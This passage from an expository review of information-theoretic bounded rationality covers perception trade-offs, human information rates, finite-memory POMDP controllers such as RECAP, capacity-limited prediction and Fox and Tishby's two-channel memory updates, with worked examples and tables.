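The two methods can keep entirely different information. Suppose a prize lies behind one of two doors, and a sound comes from the prize's side 85% of the time. The agent also sees a lamp whose current colour perfectly predicts its colour at the next step. Let Y be the whole next state, meaning the prize's position and the lamp's colour. Recording the lamp's colour then provides 1 bit of information about Y, while recording the sound's side provides only 0.39 bits. An agent that has room for 1 bit and follows the information bottleneck therefore keeps the lamp's colour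 and picks the right door half the time. An agent that codes for reward keeps the sound's side instead and picks the right door 85% of the time.

The conflict disappears if Y is only the prize's position, but choosing that Y requires knowing the task. For Kelly's gambler, the two methods agree when Y is the result of the race, because each bit of information about the result raises the growth rate by the same amount.

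### Perception and action together

In *Information Theory of Decisions and Actions*, Tishby and Polani (2011) extended the trade-off to the whole cycle of perceiving and acting. They defined information-to-go, which adds up the information involved in all later steps, both in the agent's choice of actions and in the world's responses. It can be calculated backwards from later steps, as the value of a policy can. The agent then weighs its expected future reward against the information it will have to process. A robot might take a longer route along a wall because a short cut across an open hall would need a steering decision at every step. Van Dijk studied a related measure and found that it can lead agents to avoid uncertainty and simplify their surroundings, which reduces what they need to perceive later.

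Genewein, Leibfried and colleagues (2015), in *Bounded Rationality, Abstraction, and Hierarchical Decision-Making*, divided the path from world to action into two limited stages. Perception turns the world state W into a percept X, and a decision stage turns X into an action A. The agent maximises

E[reward] − (1/β₁) I(W;X) − (1/β₂) I(X;A),

where 1/β₁ is the price of perceiving and 1/β₂ the price of deciding. In the solution, the probability of a percept rises with the expected reward of the actions it leads to, less the cost of choosing them. How closely the percept resembles the state has no separate influence. One of their examples is an animal that meets others of various sizes and must decide whether and how to hunt them or to flee. The best percepts group together the sizes that call for the same response.

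The decision stage therefore affects what is worth perceiving. If the parcel robot's arm jams and can only push parcels left, the robot's best perception carries 0 bits, even with a perfect scale. Van Dijk found that splitting a decision over several layers can reduce the bandwidth each layer needs, but tends to raise the requirement elsewhere unless the agent also has a memory.

### Whether useful perception is accurate

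Some cognitive scientists conclude from arguments like these that evolved perception doesn't show the world as it is. Hoffman, Singh and Prakash (2015), in *The Interface Theory of Perception*, compare perception to a computer desktop. A blue rectangular icon lets the user open a file, although the file is neither blue nor rectangular. They argue that percepts likewise guide useful behaviour without resembling the reality behind them.

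The argument relies on the fact that more of something is often not better. Suppose an animal is looking for a place to rest, and places are equally likely to be cold, cool, warm or hot, but only the cool and warm ones are safe. If the animal has one bit for temperature and uses it to separate the colder half from the warmer half, it learns something true about the order of temperatures but chooses correctly only half the time. If it uses the bit to separate mild places from extreme ones, it always chooses correctly, but cold and hot produce the same percept.

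Prakash, Stephens and colleagues (2021) gave a general version in *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception*. They compared an agent that works out the most probable world state and acts on it with one that acts directly on expected fitness. Over all possible fitness functions, the probability that the fitness strategy strictly dominates is at least (n − 3)/(n − 1), where n is the number of different percepts. This lower bound is 78% for 10 percepts and 98% for 100.

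The theorem is weaker evidence against accurate perception than these figures suggest. Its "truth" agent picks the single most probable state and ignores how uncertain that estimate is. An agent that keeps a full belief state and maximises expected fitness under it makes the same choices as the fitness agent, yet its beliefs are as accurate as its sensor allows. The theorem also averages over fitness functions in which neighbouring amounts of a resource have unrelated effects, while in nature a small change in food or warmth usually changes fitness only slightly.

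A percept can also be incomplete without being false. The parcel robot's percept "heavy" is true, although it omits the shape. The animal that flees from 58% of bushes comes closer to misperceiving, but an observer could equally say that it perceives uncertainty and acts cautiously. Rate-distortion theory determines how often each action follows each state, but not what a percept means, so it can't by itself establish which description is right.

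Marzen and DeDeo's model gives a more specific account of how much detail natural selection should preserve, though they don't address the interface theory. They define d_min as the loss from the least harmful confusion between two states. If an animal tolerates an average loss above d_min, the number of bits it needs levels off as the world becomes more varied, because new states keep appearing that it can safely treat like old ones. They compare this with web searches, where the number of keywords a user needs stays about the same even as the web grows. In one model, where the losses from confusion follow an exponential distribution, an animal that accepts 1% of the loss from random guessing needs at most 6.6 bits, however many states there are. In simulations, a few dozen percepts were enough for hundreds of states.

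Below d_min, an animal has to tell even the most similar states apart, so the number of bits it needs depends on how many states there are. If it tolerates half of d_min, the lower bound on its bits rises by half a bit each time the number of states doubles. Better neural machinery pushes animals towards finer distinctions, but below d_min the growing complexity of the environment pushes them back. Marzen and DeDeo therefore expect perception to settle near d_min, where animals can barely make the least important distinctions. Their prediction applies when the variety of the environment rises faster than the efficiency of perception. Perception near d_min can still be quite detailed, depending on how harmful it is to confuse states.

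A second reason to expect accurate perception is that animals have more than one goal. Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues (2022), in *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations*, observe that a person may want a stick for a fire and later for self-defence, but the stick looks the same either way. In their evolutionary simulations, the same perceptual system had to serve several independent goals. As the number of goals increased, the difference between perception shaped by usefulness and accurate perception disappeared.

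In the four-temperature example, suppose the animal sometimes wants to dry off, for which it needs one of the two warmer kinds of place. To tell both whether a place is good for drying off and whether it is good for resting, the animal must identify the temperature exactly, which takes 2 bits. If it has only 1 bit on average and doesn't know in advance which question will come up, its best code uses half a bit for each and is right 89% of the time. If it could adjust its perception to its current goal, 1 bit would be enough to choose correctly every time.

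How much changing goals favour accurate perception thus depends on how far perception can adapt to the current goal. Even perception shaped by one goal can be useful for another. For example, a sensor that shows only the way to a building's exit also partly reveals which corridor the agent is in. Van Dijk calls this extra information concomitant information, and found that it lets an agent with a minimal sensor explore and enter new niches.

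### How many bits people use

*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) reviews decades of measurements and estimates that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits per second. The rate for each task is the amount of uncertainty a person's actions resolve, counting only differences that affect the result, divided by the time taken. For example, a skilled typist produces 120 words a minute, or about 10 characters per second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about 1 bit, which gives 10 bits per second. How hard the typist presses the keys doesn't count, because it doesn't change the text. Typists slow down sharply when they copy random letters, which suggests that they rely on the predictability of English.

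Other tasks separate perception from movement. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it from memory. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ arrangements, and in a record solve the competitor studied it for about 5.5 seconds.

| Activity | Basis of the estimate | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits | 1,467 digits in 5 minutes | 4.9 |
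| Typing English | 10 characters per second at 1 bit each | 10 |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube | 65 bits in 5.5 seconds | 11.8 |
| Listening to English | 160 words per minute | 13 |
| Memorising a deck of cards | 226 bits in 12.74 seconds | 17.7 |
| Reading English | Reading speed | 28–45 |
| Speaking, across 17 languages | Rate of speech | 39 |
| Recognising objects | Half-second tests | 30–50 |

The estimates differ by a factor of ten, and the one for speaking is three times the one for listening, so ten bits per second is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. Earlier experiments found stable rates within a single kind of task. As *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking* recounts, Hick showed in 1952 that reaction time rises linearly with the logarithm of the number of choices, so each extra bit takes the same additional time. *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from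 a Perceptual Decision Making Task* (Wu, Dufford and colleagues, 2016) put the capacity of cognitive control, the selection and prioritising of information, at only 3 to 4 bits per second.

Zheng and Meister estimate that one cone cell in the human eye can transmit about 270 bits per second, so the 6 million cones of one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion. The optic nerve has about a million fibres and carries at most about 100 million bits per second, so the retina compresses the signal at least tenfold. The cones can transmit information at about 100 million times the rate at which behaviour expresses it.

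The figure for the cones measures their capacity to signal any pattern of light, while the figure for behaviour counts only what mattered in one task. Perception has to keep at least as much as behaviour uses, but it may need to keep much more. Suppose a person looks at a scene containing a thousand independent yes-or-no facts and then hears a question about one of them. The answer carries 1 bit, but a person who must always answer correctly needs to have kept all thousand. People do badly at this. Zheng and Meister mention dinner guests who close their eyes and try to describe the scene in front of them, and conclude that people retain little outside the focus of attention. This limits how far the argument from changing goals applies to human vision, since attention partly adapts perception to the goal.

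Critics object that the estimate leaves out most of what the nervous system does. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that it omits the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a stumble, and that including them would give "a vastly higher bit rate". He accepted the low figure for conscious tasks and memories. Sauerbrei and Pruszynski published a reply in 2025, *The Brain Works at More Than 10 Bits per Second*. Cook (2026) cites it in *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons, and cell fate* as an example of resistance to the estimate.

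Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, describes how the two positions can both hold. A person solving a Rubik's cube makes only a few decisions per second about which face to turn. Practised movements, the spinal cord, touch and the mechanics of the cube take care of the gripping, pushing and correcting that each turn requires. The estimate of 10 bits per second counts only the decisions. On this reading, the objection is right about the nervous system as a whole, but the estimate still describes how fast people choose between outcomes. Jiang adds that nobody has measured whether people also have a faster stream of thoughts that never reaches behaviour.

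The difference matters for devices that connect to the brain. Zheng and Meister argue that a blind person would gain more from a computer that describes a scene in words than from an implant that sends raw images to the retina, because people use so few bits of the image. Jiang notes that a device that reads signals from the brain may still have to record much neural activity to recover a few task-relevant bits reliably, because those bits are scattered among noisy signals.

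Long-term memory fills slowly too. In *How Much Do People Remember?*, Landauer (1986) used tests of memory for material such as text and pictures to estimate that people store roughly 2 bits per second during study and about a billion bits, or 125 megabytes, over a lifetime. Zheng and Meister calculated a higher limit by imagining a person who took in 10 bits every second for 100 years, without sleeping or forgetting. That person would store about 30 billion bits, which is less than 4 gigabytes. They put the capacity of the brain's synapses at about 50 terabytes, more than ten thousand times as much. Both estimates of stored information count what a person could show in a test, so they may miss skills and other unconscious learning. Zheng and Meister discuss one example of such learning, in kittens raised among vertical stripes, whose visual cortex partly reorganised. Even if the kittens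 had learned the new range of angles perfectly, they would have gained only about 2 bits.

### Short blocks and stored codes

R(D) limits the average information per case, so an agent may have to handle many cases together to reach it, as with the prize in 16 boxes. To sort 75% of parcels correctly, the parcel robot could weigh every second parcel and guess the rest. This uses 0.5 bits per parcel, while the minimum is 0.19. The robot could instead weigh parcels in groups of three, store one bit for whether most of the group are heavy, and sort all three to match the majority. Each parcel agrees with the majority 75% of the time, so this method achieves the same accuracy with 0.33 bits per parcel.

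Longer blocks come closer to the limit. Seven parcels, each heavy or light, can form 128 sequences. A robot can choose 16 of these so that every sequence differs from one of the 16 in at most one place. Storing whichever of the 16 is nearest to the actual sequence takes 4 bits, or 0.57 bits per parcel, and gives 87.5% accuracy. The theoretical minimum for that accuracy is 0.46 bits per parcel. The robot can use such blocks for a record it will consult later, but not when each parcel must leave the belt before the next arrives.

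The calculation also leaves out the size of the code itself. Suppose an observation has 30 binary features, and each of the roughly billion combinations has one of two right actions, with no pattern among them. A table of the right actions takes about a billion bits to extract 1 relevant bit per observation. If the right action instead depends on only one feature, the agent can store which one it is in about 5 bits. R(D) is the same in both cases, so it doesn't show whether an agent could hold the code in memory.

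An agent also has to find the code. The Blahut-Arimoto algorithm requires the probability of every state and the loss from every action, which a learner doesn't have at the start. Rate-distortion theory can also be applied to deciding what to learn first. Compressing early makes learning harder, too. If the parcel robot has stopped recording shape and its owner starts to pay for sorting by shape, its success rate drops to 50%. It can tell from the rewards that something has changed, but nothing it still perceives distinguishes the parcels it sorts correctly from those it doesn't. To recover, it would have to use bits to record features that had brought no reward so far.

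Biological vision reduces these demands by using the same code in many places. Zheng and Meister point out that the human retina has many millions of neurons but only about 100 types, and that each type repeats its circuit across the visual field. A change to one gene can alter the circuit at thousands of sites. If the same features are worth detecting everywhere in the image, neither the genome nor experience has to specify a separate code for each point.

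## What a small memory costs

Even a well-chosen percept helps only at the step when it arrives, unless the agent's memory keeps it. To separate the cost of a small memory from the cost of a poor sensor, one can compare two agents in the same known world. Both have the same sensor and know the rules p and σ, but one remembers its entire history and the other has B bits of memory. If V* is the best value the first can earn and V*(B) the best value the second can earn, the loss that memory alone causes is

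Loss(B) = V* − V*(B).

The loss is zero when 2^B memory states are enough to act optimally. It never rises as B grows, because a larger memory can simulate a smaller one. This loss doesn't include the extra memory an agent needs to learn the rules of an unknown world.

### Finite-state controllers

An agent with B bits of memory is a finite-state controller with at most 2^B memory states. *My Brain is Full* (2013) describes two ways to define such a controller. In Eric Hansen's version, each memory state stands for one action, and the next observation selects the next memory state. The tiger controller with five memory states is of this type. In the other version, the old memory state and the current observation determine both the action and the next memory state. The agent can then open a door in direct response to a report that brings the difference to 2, so one round of the tiger problem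 takes only three memory states, for differences of −1, 0 and 1, and the agent needs 2 bits instead of 3.

*Finite-Memory Control of POMDPs* (Kutay, Eryilmaz and Shroff, 2026) uses the second version, so the controller needs memory only for the past, not for the current observation. The controllers may also choose at random, and their rules may change over time, so keeping track of time uses no memory either.

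Trying every possible controller to find the best one is rarely practical. Consider a robot with four actions, two possible observations and 16 memory states. For each of the 32 combinations of memory state and observation, a deterministic controller specifies one of 64 combinations of action and next memory state, so there are 64³², or about 6 × 10⁵⁷, possible controllers. *POMDPs under Probabilistic Semantics* (Chatterjee and Chmelík, 2013) proves that if the number of memory states isn't fixed in advance, no algorithm can decide, for every POMDP, whether some finite-memory controller keeps the long-run average reward at or above a given level with probability 1. An algorithm can decide this when the level is the highest possible reward, but it takes exponential time in the worst case.

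### Beliefs that call for different actions

Kutay, Eryilmaz and Shroff avoid this search with a lower bound on the loss that holds for every controller of a given size. It relies on what they call a decision witness, a set of beliefs that an agent can't afford to confuse. The calculation has four steps:

1. Choose a time step t, and sort some of the beliefs the agent might then hold into N labelled groups. The other beliefs stay unlabelled.
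2. Check that, whatever the current observation, each label has a different best action. Find η, the least that any other action would cost in expected future reward.
3. Find P, the probability that the agent holds a labelled belief at step t.
4. Find H, the uncertainty in bits about the label once the agent has seen the current observation.

The loss is then at least

γ^t × η × P × (H − B − 1) / log₂ N,

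or zero if this is negative. The original theorem is slightly stronger, because in place of B it has the most information that any B-bit summary of the history can carry about the label.

The proof starts with a controller's total loss, which is a discounted sum over steps. Each term is how much worse the chosen action is than the best action for the belief that the full history supports. No term is negative, so counting only the steps with labelled beliefs still gives a lower bound. On those steps, choosing the right action is equivalent to identifying the label from memory and the current observation, and Fano's inequality limits how often the controller can do this. If the observation alone reveals the label, H and the bound are both zero.

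The bound is harder to use when actions affect the world, because P then depends on the controller. An agent with a poor memory may be able to avoid situations that need a good one, like the robot that follows a wall instead of crossing an open hall. A bound for all controllers has to allow for this. In both examples that Kutay and colleagues work out, the agent's actions don't affect the world, so P is the same for every controller.

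### Sixteen positions on a ring

In the first example, a robot moves around a ring of 16 positions by a random number of places at each step, for example up to three in either direction. At every step it names its position and receives a reward of 1 if it is right. It sees its position at the start. At each later step, a beacon shows the position with probability 0.2, and otherwise a wheel sensor shows how far the robot has just moved. A robot with unlimited memory adds up the moves and is always right. With a discount factor of 0.9, its total discounted reward is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10.

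A robot with a small memory is also right whenever the beacon appears. On the other steps, it needs to remember where it was. All 16 positions are equally likely, and 2^B memory states can lead to at most 2^B different answers for any given move, so the robot is right with probability at most 2^B/16. The loss is

Loss(B) = (0.9 × 0.8 / 0.1) × (1 − 2^B/16) = 7.2 × (1 − 2^B/16).

| Memory (bits) | Success without a beacon | Value | Loss |
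|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.25% | 3.25 | 6.75 |
| 1 | 12.5% | 3.70 | 6.30 |
| 2 | 25% | 4.60 | 5.40 |
| 3 | 50% | 6.40 | 3.60 |
| 4 | 100% | 10.00 | 0 |

These losses are exact because Kutay and colleagues also give a controller that achieves them. With 2 bits, the controller stores the remainder when the robot's position is divided by 4. If the remainder is 2 and the robot moves three places forward, the new remainder is 1, whatever the exact position was. The controller can therefore always keep the remainder correct, but it has to guess which of the four positions with that remainder the robot is in.

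Storing which quarter of the ring the robot is in would also take 2 bits, but it would work less well. A robot somewhere in positions 0 to 3 that moves two places forward can't tell whether it has entered the next quarter, so its knowledge gets worse until the next beacon. A useful memory has to contain what the agent needs to update that memory, as well as what it needs to choose its next action. Storing the remainder works well here partly because only exact answers count. When a robot using the remainder guesses wrong, it is at least four places off, so the remainder would have less of an advantage if near misses also counted.

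Each bit in the table adds twice as much value as the one before: 0.45, 0.90, 1.80 and 3.60. In the rate-distortion curves for perception, by contrast, the first bits are worth the most. The difference comes from the hard cap, under which each extra bit doubles the number of positions the robot can tell apart. If the 2-bit limit applied only to average mutual information, the ceiling on success without a beacon would be 71% instead of 25%.

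The table comes from counting possible answers. The general theorem, which uses Fano's inequality, gives a much weaker bound here. For a 2-bit memory, it implies an error rate of at least (4 − 2 − 1)/4, or 25%, when the true rate is 75%. Summed over all steps, that gives a loss of at least 1.8, when the true loss is 5.4. For a 3-bit memory, the theorem's lower bound on the loss is zero, although the true loss is 3.6.

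The result is also less precise when the sensor sometimes fails. If one reading in ten is blank, the formulas put the loss with a 2-bit memory between about 3.6 and 6.2. The range is this wide partly because the upper figure compares the controller with a robot that is always right, which no robot can be when some readings are blank, even with unlimited memory.

In the second example, an agent must identify which of several hidden sources is active from noisy one-bit signals. With 16 sources and a 1-bit memory, the formula gives zero until the agent has received more than 3,700 signals. At a discount factor of 0.9, a reward that far in the future is worth almost nothing. The example shows that decision witnesses exist in other kinds of problem, but its bound has little numerical value.

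### Choosing which beliefs to store

Kutay and colleagues show that a simple way to use a small memory, keeping the last few observations, can fail. Suppose an agent must guess at every step whether a hidden message is 0 or 1. At each step, it receives a noisy report of the message and learns how many steps old the message is. A new message can replace the old one at any step, and always does so after seven. With 3 bits, the agent can store how many reports of the current message were 1, a number from 0 to 7, and this is enough to act optimally. If it instead uses the 3 bits to keep the previous three reports, it can't distinguish the sequence 0000001 from 1110001, because the last four reports, including the current one, are the same. The best guess is 0 after the first sequence and 1 after the second.

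In more complicated problems, no such obvious summary exists. The method that Kutay and colleagues propose, called RECAP, chooses a list of at most 2^B beliefs for the agent to use as its memory states. Between steps, the agent stores only the number of one entry on the list. At each step it does the following:

1. It updates the listed belief with the new observation, using Bayes' rule.
2. It takes the action that a planner recommends for the updated belief.
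3. It uses the rules of the world to predict its belief just before the next observation.
4. It finds the listed belief nearest to this prediction and stores its number.

To build the list, RECAP samples 256 beliefs from simulated runs. It starts with a widely spaced selection, then tries replacing entries one at a time and keeps each replacement that improves a score. The score gives 50% of its weight to the reward lost by acting on a listed belief instead of the actual one, 30% to how far the belief drifts during one cycle of updating and rounding, and 20% to the distance between the sampled beliefs and their nearest entries. The drift term plays the same role as the remainder on the ring, since it favours memory states from which the agent can work out the next one.

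Kutay and colleagues tested RECAP on 11 standard POMDPs with 4 to 39 world states, using 2 to 4 bits of memory. They compared it with six other ways to choose memory states, using the same planner for all of them. RECAP had or tied for the best average reward on nine problems and came second on the other two. The table shows results for five of the problems, including the two where RECAP came second.

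| Problem | Memory (bits) | RECAP | Best other method | Full belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Docking a shuttle | 3 | 32.94 | 28.23 | 32.94 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 4 | 3.71 | 1.48 | 3.73 |
| Two-level grid | 4 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 2.08 |
| Managing server load | 3 | 272.6 | 275.6 | 290.1 |
| Noisy corridor | 3 | 1.11 | 1.24 | 1.24 |

RECAP had its largest advantages on the shuttle and the two grids, where the agent can learn little about its location from a single observation. Keeping recent observations earned nothing on the shuttle problem. On the server load problem, rewards varied so much between runs that chance could explain the difference between the top two methods.

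On the two-level grid, RECAP earned less than a third of what the same planner earned with the full belief. It is unclear how much of that gap a better 4-bit memory could close, and Kutay and colleagues leave the comparison between practical controllers and the lower bound to future work. They also prove an upper bound on RECAP's loss, but it doesn't cover these experiments, so the case for RECAP rests on the measured results. Before each update, RECAP mixes a 2% share of a uniform distribution into the stored belief, and with that share the bound applies only to discount factors below about 0.01.

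The limit of B bits, like R(D), does not include the size of the code, which here consists of the list of beliefs, the planner and the model of the world.

### Predicting a drifting quantity

For one class of problems, a short formula gives the exact value of each extra bit. Wen, Precup and colleagues (2025), in *Capacity-Constrained Continual Learning*, studied an agent that predicts a quantity which drifts at random and which it sees only through a noisy sensor. The agent knows the rules of the drift and the noise, and its loss is the average squared error. In the long run, with B bits of memory, the lowest possible loss is

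L(B) = L∞ + (L₀ − L∞) / 4^B,

where L₀ is the loss with no memory and L∞ the loss with unlimited memory. Each bit divides the excess over L∞ by four.

Suppose the quantity is a room's temperature, measured from its long-run average. At each step, the temperature keeps 0.9 of its previous value and a random disturbance is added. The disturbance and the thermometer's error each have a variance of 1. An agent with no information predicts the average every time, so its loss is the temperature's variance, 1/(1 − 0.9²) = 5.26. An agent with unlimited memory can use a Kalman filter, the standard step-by-step method for combining noisy readings, which lowers the loss to 0.60. With 1 bit of memory, the loss is 1.76, with 2 bits it is 0.89, and with 3 bits it is 0.67.

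The formula comes from applying the rate-distortion function for normal distributions to the agent's rough stored copy of the Kalman filter's estimate. That estimate has a variance of 5.26 − 0.60 = 4.67 (calculated from unrounded values). The remaining 0.60 comes from the thermometer and the latest disturbances, and no amount of memory can remove it.

Wen and colleagues cap the average mutual information between the memory and the history, not the number of memory states. A memory with only two states would have a loss of at least 2.29, compared with 1.76 when the average mutual information is 1 bit.

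Their limit also includes the current reading, which has to pass through memory before the agent can use it. If the current reading didn't count toward the limit, as in the definition of Kutay and colleagues, the agent could reach a loss of 0.84 without remembering anything. That is better than 2 bits achieve in the table from Wen's formula, and remembering the past could then lower the loss only from 0.84 to 0.60. How much a bit of memory lowers the loss therefore depends on whether the current reading counts toward the limit.

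### Sharing memory among several quantities

An agent that tracks several independent quantities has to divide its bits among them. Each quantity starts with an excess of L₀ − L∞, and the best rule is to give each small additional amount of memory to the quantity with the largest remaining excess. This rule, which engineers call water-filling, brings all the quantities that receive memory down to the same excess. Any quantity that starts below that level receives none.

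An agent with 2 bits of memory for three quantities, with excesses of 16, 4 and 1, does best by giving 1.5 bits to the first, 0.5 to the second and none to the third. This leaves excesses of 2, 2 and 1, a total of 5, whereas dividing the bits equally would leave 8.3. Under the best division, the third quantity gets memory only once the agent has more than 3 bits, because until then memory used for the other two reduces the loss by more.

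Slowly changing quantities tend to have a large excess because old readings stay informative and the quantities wander far from their average. In one example from Wen and colleagues, an agent tracks 300 quantities in three groups of 100, which keep 0.99, 0.95 and 0.9 of their value at each step. Every noise term has a variance of 1. The paper's formula assigns the slowest group all of the first 118 bits of memory, and assigns the fastest group none until the total reaches about 223.

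An agent should give less memory to a quantity it measures with a poor sensor, because there is less to remember about it. In another example, two groups of quantities drift in the same way, but the agent measures one group far more accurately. The excess is about 10.2 for each well-measured quantity and 3.3 for each poorly measured one. When memory is short, the agent should therefore ignore the poor readings, even though it is more uncertain about those quantities.

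### When step-by-step updating costs nothing

The formula for L(B) applies to an agent that can compress its full history afresh at every step. A real agent has only its old memory and the new reading. Wen and colleagues proved that this restriction makes no difference for a single quantity, or for several that drift independently and have separate sensors.

The reason is that old rounding errors shrink with each update. The Kalman filter updates its estimate of the room's temperature by multiplying the old estimate by 0.36 and adding a share of the new reading. Any error in the stored copy is also multiplied by 0.36, so only 13% of its variance is left after one step. This leaves room for the rounding error the agent makes when it stores the new estimate.

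When quantities influence one another, an agent that stores only some of them may lack something it needs for its next update. Suppose outdoor temperature affects indoor temperature, and the agent has enough memory for only the indoor one. The robot on the ring has a similar problem if it stores only its quarter. Wen and colleagues show that updating causes no loss in the long run if the update doesn't depend on anything the agent has left out and rounding errors don't grow. In their example with linked pairs of quantities, these conditions fail when total memory is small, and the best way to divide the memory is then unknown. They also leave open whether an agent could sometimes avoid the loss when the conditions fail.

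### Histories that no small agent can tell apart

The results so far give the loss for a given memory limit. A related question is which differences between histories could ever matter to an agent with a small memory. The Myhill-Nerode theorem, a classical result about formal languages, answers a similar question for machines that read strings of symbols and accept or reject them. Two beginnings of a string belong to the same group if every continuation gives the same verdict for both, and the smallest machine that gives the correct verdicts needs one state per group.

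*The Myhill–Nerode Theorem for Bounded Interaction* (Nixon, 2026) replaces the continuations in the original theorem with finite-state controllers. Given a family of controllers and a fixed number of steps, two observation histories of equal length are equivalent if, for every controller in the family, future observations have the same probabilities after both. Merging equivalent histories gives the smallest history-based model that predicts correctly for the whole family, and this model is unique. A smaller family of controllers can detect fewer differences, so its model merges at least as many histories.

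The choice of controller family can greatly affect how many histories merge. Over ten steps, the tiger problem has 2,047 observation histories. For controllers that repeat one action forever, these merge into 56 groups. If the controllers can also change their action according to a clock, 1,024 groups remain, the same number as if only the complete histories merged, since nothing happens after them. The order of the observations matters for controllers with a clock because they can open a door partway through, which moves the tiger.

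Unlike the beliefs in a decision witness, this grouping does not depend on reward. It separates two histories that predict different lamp colours even if no reward depends on the lamp. Merging histories is guaranteed to preserve the agent's expected reward exactly only if the reward can be calculated from the agent's observations and actions. The usual reward in the tiger problem depends on where the hidden tiger is. Nixon gives an approximate bound for such cases, but it is too loose to be informative for the tiger problem.

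### Recalling past scenes

Some tasks don't reveal in advance what an agent will need to remember. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Budget-Constrained Embodied Perception*, consider a robot or wearable assistant that passes through N scenes, each with d details, such as the colour of an object. Each detail takes one of k equally likely values, independently of the others. Afterwards somebody asks about one detail, chosen at random. If the agent has kept only m bits, its error rate is at least

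1 − (m/(Nd) + 1) / log₂ k.

The test environment has 300 scenes with 9,600 details in total, each with eight possible values. Recording everything would take 28,800 bits. An agent with 6,144 bits of memory, or 0.64 bits per detail, can answer at most 54.7% of questions correctly. The limit also applies to captions, maps and learned summaries, because they must fit in the same 6,144 bits.

The formula uses the short form of Fano's inequality, so it is somewhat loose. As the number of scenes grows, its ceiling on accuracy falls to 33%, even though an agent that remembers almost nothing would be right only about 12.5% of the time. With few enough details, the ceiling exceeds 100% and so doesn't limit accuracy at all. Lin and colleagues report that this happened in an earlier version of their test with 1,350 details.

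How the agent uses its bits also matters. If it stores as many details as fit and guesses the others, it answers about 31% of questions correctly. Rate-distortion theory implies that a code that spreads the same bits over all the details can reach about 51%. The noisy sensor did better than the intermittent one in the four-door example for a similar reason.

An agent can avoid the bound by saving the original images and looking up the relevant ones when a question arrives. Lin and colleagues tested this with seven AI models that could process 4,096 tokens (small units of text or image) per decision. The models answered 75–94% of questions about past scenes correctly with these lookups, compared with 3–19% when the images were chosen without regard to the question. Adding a running summary that the model updated itself made the results worse. Removing the summary raised the main model's average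 score from 35.4 to 58.0. A running count of objects over 300 scenes stays wrong after a single missed update, and the models made mistakes too often to keep the count accurate.

The agent carries the saved images from step to step, so it has a large memory by the definition of memory state used here. But it can read only a limited amount of that memory before it has to answer.

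## Memory update rate: remembering against observing again

An agent with a large memory may still be able to add only a little information to it, or carry only a little of it forward, at each step. If such an agent will need a fact again, it can carry the fact forward or drop it and observe it again later. Carrying it forward uses some of the retention rate, and observing it again uses some of the intake rate, so each rate can partly make up for a shortage of the other.

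### Two channels, three inequalities

Fox and Tishby (2012), in *Bounded Planning in Passive POMDPs*, put separate caps on the two rates. In a passive POMDP the agent's actions affect its costs but not the world, as when someone bets on a race. At each step the agent combines its old memory state M with an observation O into a new memory state M′. The new memory state also serves as the action, so the cost d(w, m′) depends only on the world state and on what the agent now holds in memory. The retention rate has a cap R_M and the intake rate a cap R_S, both in bits per step. Averaged over all steps, the agent must satisfy

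I(M; M′ | O) ≤ R_M,

I(O; M′ | M) ≤ R_S,

I(M, O; M′) ≤ R_M + R_S.

The first line measures the information in the new memory that the observation could not have supplied, so it must have come through the retention channel. The second measures the information that the old memory could not have supplied. The third measures all the information in the new memory, including what the old memory and the observation share.

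Two channels need three conditions because of that shared part. Suppose the old memory holds two random bits, A and C, the observation shows B and C, and the agent wants to store all three. Only the old memory has A and only the observation has B, so each channel must carry at least 1 bit. If each could carry only 1 bit, the first two conditions would be met, but neither channel would have room for C. The third condition requires 3 bits in total, and the agent can either retain C or observe it again. The third condition adds nothing if the agent stores only whether an old bit and a new bit differ. The new memory then holds 1 bit, so the third condition requires only 1 bit in total, but each channel must already carry 1 bit for the agent to compare them.

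The conditions assume that memory and perception can coordinate, so that the sensor does not resend information already in memory. Fox and Tishby justify this by noting that memory interacts with perception in animals. An agent whose sensor output cannot depend on its memory might need higher rates.

### The best update rule

Each cap corresponds to a price on information. Let γ_M be the price of retention, γ_S the price of intake, γ_C the price of the combined total, and γ their sum. For a single step, the best update rule is

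q(m′ | m, o) = q(m′)^(γ_C/γ) × q(m′ | o)^(γ_M/γ) × q(m′ | m)^(γ_S/γ) × exp(−expected cost / γ) / Z,

where the expected cost is that of ending in m′ after holding m and seeing o, and Z makes the probabilities add to 1. The first three factors describe the agent's habits: how often it ends in m′ overall, how often it does so after this observation, and how often it does so from this old memory state. If retention is expensive, the second factor dominates and the agent updates almost as if it had only the observation. If intake is expensive, the third dominates and the agent mostly does what its old memory suggests. The exponential then shifts the update towards memory states with a low cost.

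The habits depend on the rule and the rule on the habits, as in the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm. For one step the problem is convex, and recalculating each from the other in turn leads to the global optimum. For a whole sequence, Fox and Tishby use a forward-backward algorithm:

1. Start with any update rule for each step.
2. Working forwards, calculate how likely each combination of memory state and world state is at each step.
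3. Working backwards from the last step, find the best rule for each step given the rules for the later ones. For those later steps, use either the newly found rules or the ones from the previous round, whichever cost less.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the total cost, including the charge for information, stops falling.

The total can never rise from one round to the next, but the algorithm may stop at a local optimum, where changing any single step's rule would not lower the total further. Suppose something an agent sees at step 5 would be useful at step 20, but its rule for step 5 doesn't store it and its rule for step 10 would discard it. Changing either rule alone brings no benefit, so the agent would have to change both at once. Fox and Tishby found much better local optima when they started with high penalties on information, lowered them gradually, and began each run from the previous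 result.

### A binary state and a horse race

Fox and Tishby's first simulation lasts 30 steps. The world has two states and stays in the same one with probability 0.8 at each step. The agent sees the state correctly with probability 0.8. Its memory also has two states, and it incurs a penalty of 1 whenever its memory state differs from the world state. The simulation found the lowest error rate for each pair of caps on retention and intake. Lower error requires higher rates, but for the same error, the agent can take in less information if it retains more. In every optimal solution, the new memory contained some information available from both the previous memory and the new observation, so the third inequality always mattered.

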